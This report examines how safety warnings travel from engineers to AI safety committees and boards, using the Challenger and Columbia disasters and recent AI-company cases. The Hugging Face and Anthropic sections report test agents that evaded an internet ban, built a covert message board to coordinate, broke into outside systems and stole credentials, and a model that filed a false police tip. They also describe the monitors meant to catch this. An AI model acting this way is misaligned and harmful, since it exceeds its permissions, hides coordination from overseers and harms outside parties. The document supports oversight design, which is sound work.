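# Direct Lines Between an AI Safety Committee, Engineers and Executives

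## What AI safety committees are and what a direct line is

An AI safety committee is a standing group that reviews the ethics or safety of the AI its company builds or uses. Companies call it an ethics board, a review council or an advisory group, and its job can range from commenting on a set of principles to recommending whether a model should go on sale. Suppose one such committee meets every quarter. A week before a meeting, the product manager sends its members a dozen slides on a customer-service model that launches next month. An engineer testing the model has found that it will reveal other customers' details to anyone who phrases the request in a certain way. The product manager describes this on the slides as a minor privacy issue with a fix under way. The committee asks for more testing and sends that advice to the vice-president who promised the launch date. When the members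 next meet, the model has been in use for two months. This could happen without anyone lying, because the committee never talked to the engineer or to anyone above the vice-president.

The committee lacked a direct line at both ends. A direct line is a standing right to send and request information without a manager in between who can block or rewrite it. The right has to be standing because a committee that sees test results only when a friendly manager agrees will lose them when that manager refuses. Managers can still know what passes along the line. For example, a product manager can receive a copy of an engineer's report and add a comment, but can't edit the report before it goes out.

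Many boards of directors have little AI oversight in place for a direct line to connect to. EqualAI (2026), a US nonprofit, reports that 49% of boards have assessed AI-related risks, but only 36% have adopted a formal framework for governing AI, and 6% have set metrics for what managers report about it. These figures are not specific to AI developers, which may well do better. Where a board has set no metrics, managers decide each time what to tell the directors.

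### Where a committee sits in a company

In an ordinary company, the shareholders own the business and elect a board of directors. The board appoints, oversees and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive and the senior managers, together called the executives, run the company day to day. Engineers and researchers train, test, build and operate AI systems in technical teams that are often several levels below the executives. Each level has authority over the one below it, and most information moves up one level at a time.

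Many directors work part-time and rely on what managers tell them, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board*. Directors therefore get their facts from the executives they are supposed to check. Schuett and colleagues conclude that directors need an independent ally inside the company. Internal audit, the department that checks whether a company's own controls work, can be that ally, and so can a safety committee.

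Safety committees sit at different levels of a company. A staff committee is made up of employees, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the risks of models and recommends safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). A board committee is made up of directors, like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. An outside advisory board is made up of people from outside the company who advise it but have no legal power over it. The German software company SAP has both an outside advisory board for AI ethics and an internal ethics committee, according to *SCOR* (2025), a paper that proposes a framework for responsible AI.

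Few boards have a technology committee. The consultancy PwC reports that 17% of boards in the S&P 500 index of large US companies have one, up from 15% in 2021. Among AI developers, politics may now speed up their adoption. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord with four layers of control, the top one being an independent committee of the board of directors. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that this committee should receive reports from the teams that run the controls on the models and from internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

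The accord is voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the government announced no means of enforcing it. The companies have since agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, but they only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. If executives write the reports, even a committee that meets on time and receives every report it is due can end up in the same position as the quarterly committee.

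### Reporting, access and authority

If a committee "reports to the board", it may have a reporting line, a right of access or a power to decide. A reporting line determines who sets the committee's tasks, pay, budget and tenure. A right of access lets it read documents and test results, question people or attend a meeting. A power to decide lets it start or stop something on its own authority. A committee can have any one of these without the other two.

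A staff committee whose chair reports to the chief executive has a very short reporting line, but its members may still struggle to get test results, and executives may ignore their advice. The organisation chart shows who can cut the committee's budget, but not whether the committee gets the information it needs or influences decisions.

An observer has access but no power to decide. OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit foundation that controls it and one for the commercial company. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 to serve on its safety committee, as Christiano (2026) explains in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He also attends the commercial company's board, Stokel-Walker reports, but as an observer without a vote. An outside advisory board with a contractual right to read every safety test would similarly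 be well informed but unable to stop anything. Insiders can also lack the power to decide. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

Meta's Oversight Board comes close to having power without the other two. Its members are outsiders who make binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. They work under contract to a separate company, funded by a trust that Meta funds several years in advance, so Meta's managers do not set their tasks or pay. Schuett and colleagues, writing in 2023, knew of no other ethics board whose decisions bound a company. They also observe that outside boards in general have to work from public information and whatever the company decides to share. A board with binding power could therefore overrule a company's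 decision without seeing evidence that the company withheld.

An independent trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. This gives the trust a great deal of power over who sits on the board, but it is less clear whether that power extends to decisions about a particular release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate for the company to defer to its board on such questions.

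A direct line is a form of access. It doesn't give a committee a veto or change which managers set its members' pay. Those managers can still undermine both the committee's access and any veto it has. For example, a manager who sets an engineer's bonus can influence what goes into the engineer's report without blocking it.

### Four flows of information and decisions

For a committee to change anything, engineers have to report their findings to it, and it has to report them to executives and directors. Decisions then have to reach the product teams. Staff who disagree with what their managers are doing also need a way to appeal.

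The quarterly committee's problems began with the findings it received from lower in the company. Schuett and colleagues note that a company can, on purpose or by accident, withhold information from a committee, overemphasize or misdescribe it, send it late, or bury the important part in a long document. One remedy they suggest is a liaison, a committee member who sits in on a project team's meetings. Engineers can also join the committee's discussions, as at Microsoft, where the Aether committee invites them to its working groups. Schuett and colleagues don't consider any single source fully reliable, so they advise using several and checking them against each other. Managers' reports may be too optimistic and whistleblowers' too pessimistic, and they expect the most objective information to come from internal auditors and outside assurance firms.

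Schuett and colleagues think a committee will reduce risk more easily if it has a direct channel to the board of directors, ideally to a committee of directors that deals with risk. The channel only works if someone on the board receives the warnings. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, has a policy requiring its engineers to tell the leadership team and the board immediately when a model's test results pass a set threshold. The policy describes a very direct line, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, gave Magic 10% on whether a board committee oversees risk decisions, because the policy leaves it unclear whether one exists. The directors also need the expertise to understand a warning and the will to act on it. Schuett and colleagues say an ethics board usually cannot force them to act.

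Communication from the committee and executives back to engineers gets less attention. If the committee or an executive decides that a model needs another month of testing, someone has to tell the team in terms it can act on, and later check whether it did. Schuett and colleagues include this among their design questions, asking what a board should record and who should see the record. One of their examples is Meta's Oversight Board, which must circulate minutes to its own members within a week. But an engineer preparing a release needs to know the decision, the reason for it, and the test that would satisfy the committee.

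An engineer makes an appeal when the ordinary route has failed. Schuett and colleagues imagine an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw in a model. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. A safety committee could give this engineer a protected channel, which is a confidential way to raise a concern past a manager, with a ban on retaliation. The committee might take the case to the directors responsible for risk, who can confront management. Or it might advise the engineer on getting a lawyer or going to a government agency or the press. Because the committee belongs to the company or has a contract with it, the engineer can show it sensitive material with less worry about confidentiality than when showing it to an outsider.

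This role works only if staff know about it and trust the committee to perform it, and if at least one member has experience with whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues call the role very promising but warn that it "could easily make things worse". For example, a committee that cannot protect the engineer may end up only revealing to management who complained. An appeal can bring the committee something that a manager kept from it, but it does not help when a decision never reaches the product team.

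### Schuett, Reuel and Carlier's design questions

Much of the above draws on a conceptual paper by Schuett and colleagues, which is the fullest treatment of how to set up such a body. They sort the options, argue about each, and illustrate them with boards that existed at the time. They do not test any design, so their judgements about what would reduce risk are reasoned expectations. They use "ethics board" broadly, for any collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and ask five questions about such a body.

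| Question | Options and sub-questions |
|---|---|
| What is it responsible for? | Advising the board of directors; overseeing releases and publications; supporting risk assessments; reviewing how the company manages risk; interpreting ethics principles; serving as a contact point for whistleblowers |
| What is its legal structure? | Part of the company, or a separate entity with a contract; with or without subcommittees and liaisons |
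| Who sits on it? | How members join and leave; how many there are; their expertise and seniority; their hours and pay |
| How does it decide? | Majority and quorum; how often it meets and who can call a meeting; what it records; whether its decisions bind the company |
| What resources does it have? | Money and where it comes from; information; outside expertise |

The rules on meetings and quorum in this table strongly affect whether a direct line works. A board that can hold extra meetings only when the company asks for one cannot respond properly to an emergency. Google's short-lived outside council planned four meetings a year, and the ethics board of Axon, which makes tasers, had two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between. Schuett and colleagues would allow scheduled meetings and also meetings on set occasions, such as before the company deploys a new model. A quorum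 set too high makes a board more likely to do nothing.

Members might serve anywhere from an hour or two a week to full time. Those who give more time learn how the company works, which a board needs to know to review the company's handling of risk, but people with the right expertise and that much free time are hard to find. Seniority helps members get information and be heard, especially on a board that can only advise, although junior people often do the work. Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority and a special reason to dismiss a member, and would not allow dismissal over the substance of a decision.

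They are also fairly modest about what an ethics board adds. They present it as an extra layer of defence and say that other parts of a company could perform any of its functions. An extra layer can backfire if the teams that assess risk start to rely on the board to catch their mistakes and check less carefully themselves. This is worst when the board has time for only a quick look.

Schuett and colleagues compare how well internal and external boards can get information and challenge management. Insiders get information more easily because they know whom to ask and understand the company's habits. But senior management can disband an internal board at will, and its members have little protection if they push for something unwelcome. They also find it much harder to take an adversarial role when a safety measure would cost money. Outsiders depend less on the company's internal incentives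 and are freer to object, and a contract can make their decisions legally binding. However, they need longer to get information and understand it. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a strong external board, since it would reduce the company's own independence.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper about AI systems that companies use internally, proposes both a team of employees to supervise internal use and a separate board to oversee it. The paper favours outsiders for the board because they have fewer conflicts of interest and may be more willing to open further inquiries. This proposal is also untested, though SAP's two committees show that a company can at least run both kinds of body side by side.

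The trade-off between knowing what is happening and being free to object depends partly on the committee members' rights, which a company can change. Outsiders learn some of what insiders know if they can question any engineer without asking a manager first. Employees who can report a finding to the directors in their own words are still employees, and the chief executive can still end their committee, but only after the directors have heard what it found.

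## How warnings are lost between engineers and decision-makers

A safety committee rarely sees what the engineer saw. Suppose the engineer testing the customer-service model tried 200 phrasings, and 14 of them made it reveal other customers' details. A first fix cut the number to 2, but the engineer tested it only in English. The team lead tells the product manager that the model leaked in 7% of attempts and that the fix removes most of the problem. The product manager writes "minor privacy issue, fix under way" on a slide. A committee member can't tell from the slide that the model still leaks or that the fix has been tested only in English.

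James March and Herbert Simon called this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958). Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The people who receive it can rarely check it, so they mostly judge how far they trust the sender. March and Simon saw that this gives influence to whoever summarises the evidence, because everyone higher up works from that person's version. In the example, that person is the product manager, who also wants to launch.

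Companies need summaries because a chief executive doesn't have time to read every test log. A committee can keep access to the evidence, such as through a right to ask for the 200 test results. But members will use that right only if something on the slide looks odd, and a smooth summary rarely does. It helps to require whoever writes the summary to include the main doubt. "2 of 200 attempts still leak, English only" takes up about as much space on a slide as "minor privacy issue, fix under way".

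### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Summarising loses information, and people are also reluctant to deliver bad news. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested this reluctance in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). They had student volunteers tell another student about a phone call from home, which the volunteers knew had brought either good or bad news. Volunteers with good news tended to mention that it was good, while those with bad news more often reported only that there had been a call. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

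The volunteers had very little at stake, since they hadn't caused the bad news and the student waiting for it had no power over them. In a company, the person reporting a problem may have helped to cause it, and the recipient may decide whether they are promoted. William Read's *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962) found that the managers who most wanted promotion gave their superiors a less accurate picture of their problems, especially when they didn't trust the superior. The study was small and showed only a correlation, but the result fits the experiments. Fear of retaliation can also silence people, but they hold back bad news even without it.

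Engineers may be less prone to this than Rosen and Tesser's students, because finding faults is part of their job and failed tests are routine. The reluctance is probably strongest a level or two higher, where a manager has to tell a vice-president that the launch date is at risk. The experiment also suggests why the loss is hard to notice. The student received a message and had no reason to think part of it was missing. Similarly, a committee that gets a punctual monthly report from managers has little reason to suspect that something has been left out.

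### Structural secrecy and the Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board. In the cold weather, rubber seals called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the joints on the coldest earlier flight. Thirty-four people at three sites discussed this by telephone. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, challenged the engineers' data. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers during it, and then recommended launching. The people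 at the other two sites did not hear that the engineers still objected. The Marshall managers considered the matter settled at their level and did not raise it with the senior officials who gave the final approval.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure keeps people from knowing and understanding what is going on in it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Specialists understand their own component but little of the next one, and documents pile up faster than anyone can read them. NASA reviewed each flight in several tiers, and the account of a problem got shorter at every tier, so the officials at the top relied on the level below having done its work.

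Earlier flights had returned safely with damaged O-rings, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, a process Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. The engineers' charts were also ambiguous because they showed damage on a warm flight as well as on the coldest one, so the warning looked like a weak argument about a familiar problem.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident put more weight on the managers' conduct. It criticised Marshall's tendency to contain serious problems and resolve them internally, and thought it highly unlikely that the senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Vaughan replies that the managers largely followed NASA's rules on what to report upward. The disagreement matters for a committee's design because a company can replace managers who hide warnings, but if the rules let honest managers drop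 warnings, their replacements will do the same. The commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative, whose job most resembled a safety committee's, to the telephone conference.

### What a second route adds

A committee can miss most warnings even when each person who relays them is fairly reliable. Suppose a warning has to pass through four people, and each passes it on with probability 0.8. It reaches the committee with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41.

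If the engineer also has a separate line to the committee that works only half the time, the warning is lost only when both the chain (probability 0.59) and the separate line (0.5) fail. That happens with probability 0.59 × 0.5, or about 0.30, so the warning arrives about 70% of the time. To do as well without the second line, the company would have to raise the reliability of each of the four handoffs from 80% to about 92%.

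This result depends on the two routes failing independently. In general, the chance that at least one route works is the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both work. The more the routes succeed and fail on the same warnings, the more is subtracted. Throughout the table, the chain delivers 41% of warnings and the separate line 50%, and only the overlap changes.

| How the routes relate | Warnings that arrive |
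|---|---|
| Chain alone | 41% |
| Separate line, failing independently | 70% |
| Both routes depend on the same engineer recognising the problem | 65% |
| Both routes work well for dramatic warnings and badly for dull ones | 57% |
| The line carries every warning the chain carries, plus a few more | 50% |

In the 65% case, the engineer recognises the problem with probability 0.8, and neither route can deliver a warning otherwise, so the total cannot exceed 80% however good the routes are. In the 57% case, half of all warnings look dramatic. The chain delivers 75% of these and the separate line 90%. For the half that look dull, the chain delivers 7% and the separate line 10%. The separate line therefore adds most for the dramatic warnings, which the committee would probably have heard about anyway.

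The percentages are invented, and real warnings usually weaken gradually instead of vanishing at one step. Still, the calculation gives a company a reason to check whether its routes are independent. Two routes are not independent if the same manager edits both reports, both rely on the same monitoring software, or everyone has come to see a fault as normal. Adding a route also adds false alarms, and a committee that gets too many may stop reading the reports.

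### The Columbia engineers' requests for images

In January 2003, NASA had several routes for warnings to reach decision-makers, but they were far from independent. About 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam struck its left wing. Staff noticed the strike on film the next day. Engineers wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit to see how bad the damage was, but nobody took the photographs. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

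In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced three requests for images and eight further missed opportunities. On the second day of the flight, the head of the group that reviewed launch film asked a shuttle manager for images. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager telephoned another NASA manager to ask for them, and Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, e-mailed a manager in the engineering department, asking "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

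Two of the managers did contact the military. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, then tried to find out from senior colleagues who needed the images. None knew of a formal requirement, and she had the effort stopped. Her decision ended requests that had been made through different routes. A NASA liaison officer later told the military that the agency needed to make sure such requests went through official channels.

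The board found other reasons for the failure. Rocha had made his request through the engineering department rather than the chain that ran the mission, which led managers to see it as something engineers would like rather than something the flight needed. His team also needed the images to show how serious the damage was, but managers wanted proof of serious damage before they would ask for images. When Rocha learned of the refusal, he drafted an angry e-mail calling it the wrong answer but never sent it. He told the investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

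The damage team had to work without pictures and used a computer model designed for much smaller debris. The foam was about 640 times the volume of the pieces in the test data, but one of the team's slides mentioned this only in its bottom lines, under a reassuring title. A manager then turned the team's presentation into a short spoken summary for Ham's meeting. The board wrote that "uncertainties and assumptions that signaled danger dropped out of the information chain", which is an example of what March and Simon described.

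NASA's headquarters safety staff also heard about the request for images. A safety manager raised it with a colleague at the space centre in Houston and with the head of NASA's safety office, but neither conversation led to action. A committee in that position would have had a direct line to the technical staff without changing the outcome.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, which would own the shuttle's technical requirements and alone decide on exceptions to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready for launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also recommended making it a standard requirement to photograph every shuttle in orbit. Under that rule, engineers would not have had to convince managers that their concerns justified getting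 images.

NASA later set up independent technical authorities, and in June 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because of the risk from foam. Administrator Michael Griffin heard their objections and launched anyway, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight ended safely, though that doesn't prove the decision was right. Unlike the senior officials responsible for the Challenger launch, Griffin knew that the experts disagreed.

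Vaughan helped write the Columbia board's comparison of the Challenger and Columbia accidents. They happened 17 years apart, under largely different managers, which supports her view that NASA's structure was more at fault than the people.

### Who knew what in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps. These agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with agents on other tasks, but they had found ways to get online and had turned an internal server into a message board. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that lets readers trace what its staff knew beforehand.

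| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing went on |
| 27 June | On-call responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the message board | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that the server's security had failed at administrator level; their leaders did not grasp that agents had a message board or why it mattered | They took the server offline and fixed known weaknesses; testing resumed on 7 July |
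| 17 July | Staff had learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | They asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity; nobody yet linked it to Hugging Face | They investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Responders found that their agents held credentials stolen from Hugging Face | They told Hugging Face, and informed the public the next day |

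By 27 June, the people who handled the June alert had identified the message board. On 5 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know what it was. OpenAI has not explained where the information was lost. One plausible explanation is that people passed on the conclusion that there was "no need to stop the test" without the evidence behind it. Another is that staff saw the July problem as a damaged server. Repairing the server happened to wipe the message board, but the agents still tended to build one, and they had built another by 8 July.

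News coverage tends to treat OpenAI as if everyone in it knew the same things. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes the company as having known in late May that its models were reaching the internet. One team had seen this, which does not mean the company as a whole knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is more accurate in writing that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. On-call staff saw the sign in June but judged it tolerable, and leaders in July never recognised it.

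A more direct warning also failed. Months before the incident, two employees e-mailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation republished by The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The AI researcher Gary Marcus quotes more of the investigation in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), including the employees' statement that no new security measures followed. Their warning concerned monitoring in general and not the message board, but it went straight to executives with nobody in between to soften it.

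Almost all the evidence about the human side of the incident comes from OpenAI. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved and reasoned. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives 26 June to 13 July as the dates in scope, while *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Neither range covers the team that saw the first signs in May. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers OpenAI's own report incomplete because it contains essentially none of its employees'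 reasoning. He has a point, because OpenAI hasn't said why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, which is probably the most useful thing another company could learn from the incident.

### OpenAI's verdict and its 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post accompanying the report, lists weaknesses in how the company responded to and escalated early warning signs among the causes. The post says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report of the same day says "could have". The difference is small, but by writing "should", OpenAI admits that staff had enough information to act on.

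OpenAI is expanding its safety incident plan with a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by a model that go against what its developers intended. The procedure will grade such behaviour by severity and specify which kinds staff must escalate. OpenAI gives unauthorised coordination between agents, which the team saw in May, as one example. The rules will cover what employees notice as well as what software detects. They will also name the teams that must respond and set out who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. These written conditions resemble the review triggers that can bring a project to a committee. OpenAI also reports that its safety governance bodies, including the board's committee, have been reviewing the investigation, though it doesn't say what they knew in May or June.

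Under OpenAI's new targets, chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the models' written reasoning, should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If the paged teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If both targets are met, a severe problem should lead to a pause within about an hour. OpenAI is also working on tools that would end a test when nobody answers the page.

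The pause rule moves the burden of proof from the people raising a concern to the responders. On 27 June the test continued because the responders saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule it would stop unless they could show that nothing was wrong. The Columbia engineers also carried the burden of proof, and a rule like this would have got them the photographs they wanted.

It's less certain that the rule would have worked on 27 June itself. The responders attributed the alert to a cybersecurity test, in which agents are supposed to attack things, and a tired responder might count an explained alert as a false positive. The rule also applies only to the alerts that the system ranks as most severe, and "expected to pause" still leaves the decision to people who may know that a release is waiting. A safety committee could fairly easily check whether the rule works by asking for a list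 of severe alerts, the times of each page and pause, and the reason for every decision not to pause.

Better detection would have helped too. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In May and June, people noticed the behaviour but drew the wrong conclusions and did not tell the right people. From 8 to 19 July, the agents were active again and OpenAI's staff did not notice. The earlier failure seems more serious, because a proper response then might have kept the tests from resuming on 7 July.

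### Anthropic's false police tip

Anthropic had a much less harmful incident that took longer to come to light. On 18 July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form and claimed it might have information about a case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

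Anthropic described the case two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended model actions, and judged their real-world impact minimal. But the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

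Most of the delay seems to have come from detecting the false tip rather than reporting it. Anthropic found the tip more than two months after the model sent it, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). That puts the discovery after 18 September and leaves at most 19 of the 81 days for investigating, telling senior staff and contacting the police. Nineteen days would still be slow for a false statement in a murder case. But no employee could have escalated the tip during the first two months, because none had noticed it. Even a committee that could question every engineer at Anthropic would not have learned about it in August.

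Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The company has also built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier looks for models that try to escape a test or unexpectedly get onto the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the task stops before people discuss it, nobody has 30 minutes to talk themselves into continuing. The classifier would probably have missed the police tip, however, because that test deliberately gave the model internet access.

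Another Anthropic case went unnoticed for even longer. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the company began reviewing its old cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's disclosure in July. The company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what models did, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found a fourth case, from January, only in August, when staff assembling material for METR came across a set of transcripts the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

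Anthropic's staff started the review because of another company's announcement, and found the fourth case because outsiders were due to receive the records. A safety committee can give staff a similar reason to look by regularly requesting a batch of raw test records chosen by its members. Whoever collects the records may find something that no engineer knew to report.

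## How technical work reaches the committee

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). A committee that met four times a year would have about 600 to consider at each meeting. Its members could look closely at only a few, so whoever chose those few would largely decide what the committee knew.

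Companies have five main ways of bringing technical work to a committee, and large companies usually combine several.

| Route | What reaches the committee | Who filters it | Where it tends to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary consultation | Questions and worries that staff choose to raise | The person with the question | Teams in a hurry don't ask |
| Review triggers | Every project or finding that meets a written condition | Whoever answers the screening questions | Vague conditions, optimistic answers |
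| Register of AI systems | A list of what the company builds and runs | Whoever enters and updates the records | Missing or outdated entries |
| Reviewers inside teams | What a colleague sees in daily work | The reviewer, and the manager who sets the reviewer's pay | The reviewer depends on that manager |
| Direct access to test results and incident logs | Records as the engineers left them | Whoever designs the tests and the logging | Too many records, gaps in them, and members who can't interpret them |

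### Voluntary consultation

Microsoft started with voluntary consultation. Its president, Brad Smith, and the research director Eric Horvitz founded the Aether committee in 2016 to advise senior leaders on AI, according to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website. Specialists did most of the technical work in working groups. *Our approach to responsible AI*, a Microsoft fact sheet from 2020, lists six, on sensitive uses, bias and fairness, explaining what models do, reliability and safety, interaction between people and AI, and engineering practice. For example, a team whose loan model treated two groups of applicants differently could take its results to people who had worked on the same problem.

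Staff in any department could also raise a concern through a line called Ask-AETHER. The committee wrote reports on these concerns and sent them to senior management, according to Wright's *Research summary* (2020). The line is direct, but it carries only the concerns that people decide to send. The product manager of the customer-service model would have had no reason to use it, since a question could only delay the launch. The engineer might have assumed that someone was already working on the fix.

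Outsiders also find it hard to tell what such a line achieves. Microsoft won a $10 billion cloud computing contract from the US Defense Department in 2019, and Aether published no objection. Wright reports that Aether apparently raised a policy concern at an executive retreat that year.

In many companies, the people who answer such questions have had little time for them. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 about their work on responsible AI. Fourteen of them worked on it alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. One described facing the question "Whose job is this?" In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use, and it took their results to persuade the company to set up a full-time team. The researchers found participants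 through their own contacts and other participants, so the proportions are not industry averages. The study also doesn't include companies where nobody did this work, so it probably makes the situation look better than it was.

### Review triggers

When a project meets a review trigger, its team no longer decides whether to consult. In 2017, an Aether working group proposed that a project meeting any of three conditions be treated as a "sensitive use" that needs special review, and Microsoft still uses those conditions with small changes. A project qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could greatly affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. According to Microsoft's filing under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, such uses must be reported to the Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft set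 up this office in 2019 and put it in charge of the reviews.

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a police agency's request for face recognition. The agency wanted to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. A Microsoft employee entered these three uses in a central submission tool, which sent them to the local Responsible AI Champ, an employee who promotes the company's AI rules in one part of the business. The champ and the Office of Responsible AI gathered the facts and decided that all three cases needed to go to Aether's working group on sensitive uses.

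The group rejected using the technology in traffic stops because nobody could yet prevent the harm from its mistakes. It allowed a trial of the prison uses, provided that people stayed in control, the agency trained its staff, and the two sides kept exchanging feedback. Harder cases could go to the full Aether committee, and the senior leadership team decided those that were both novel and high-impact.

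This trigger still depended on an employee noticing that a case qualified. The conditions also call for judgement, since two people can disagree in good faith about whether a possible injury is "significant", and the one with a launch deadline will tend to say it isn't. Microsoft has since automated part of the sorting. Employees answer a few factual questions about their project, and software assigns requirements based on the answers. Microsoft has also added quality checks on these assessments.

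Factual questions are harder to answer optimistically than questions about risk. The product manager of a customer-service model that can read customers' records may sincerely write on a form that it couldn't seriously harm anyone, but would have to lie to write that it can't read the records. The committee should control the wording of the questions, because a project team that can change them can exempt itself from review.

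Microsoft's three conditions concern what a system might do in use, which a team can judge before running any tests. But engineers often find problems later. A team might fill in the form correctly in January and discover in March that the model leaks customers' details. A company therefore also needs triggers based on findings, such as any test in which a model reveals one customer's data to another. Triggers also need to apply before release, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident were still in testing.

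The Office of Responsible AI has handled more than 1,900 sensitive-use submissions since 2019, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026. That is almost nine a week, too many for part-time members, so someone else has to settle the routine cases. In the police example, the champion first looked for past decisions on similar cases and would have gone to the working group only if they didn't settle the matter. Precedents save time but go out of date. More than 30% of the latest cases involve agents or similar systems, and a ruling on face recognition offers little guidance on an agent that can send e-mail. A committee can check for outdated precedents by reading a random sample of the cases that staff closed on precedent.

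Case counts like Microsoft's show a review office's workload. To judge how well the review triggers work, a committee would need to know how many incidents came from systems that had not triggered a review.

### A register of all AI systems

Triggers mostly catch new projects. A register covers the AI systems the company already runs, listing each one's owner, purpose and known limits. When Microsoft's teams deploy another company's AI application, for example, they record its intended uses, operating context and limitations in an internal registry.

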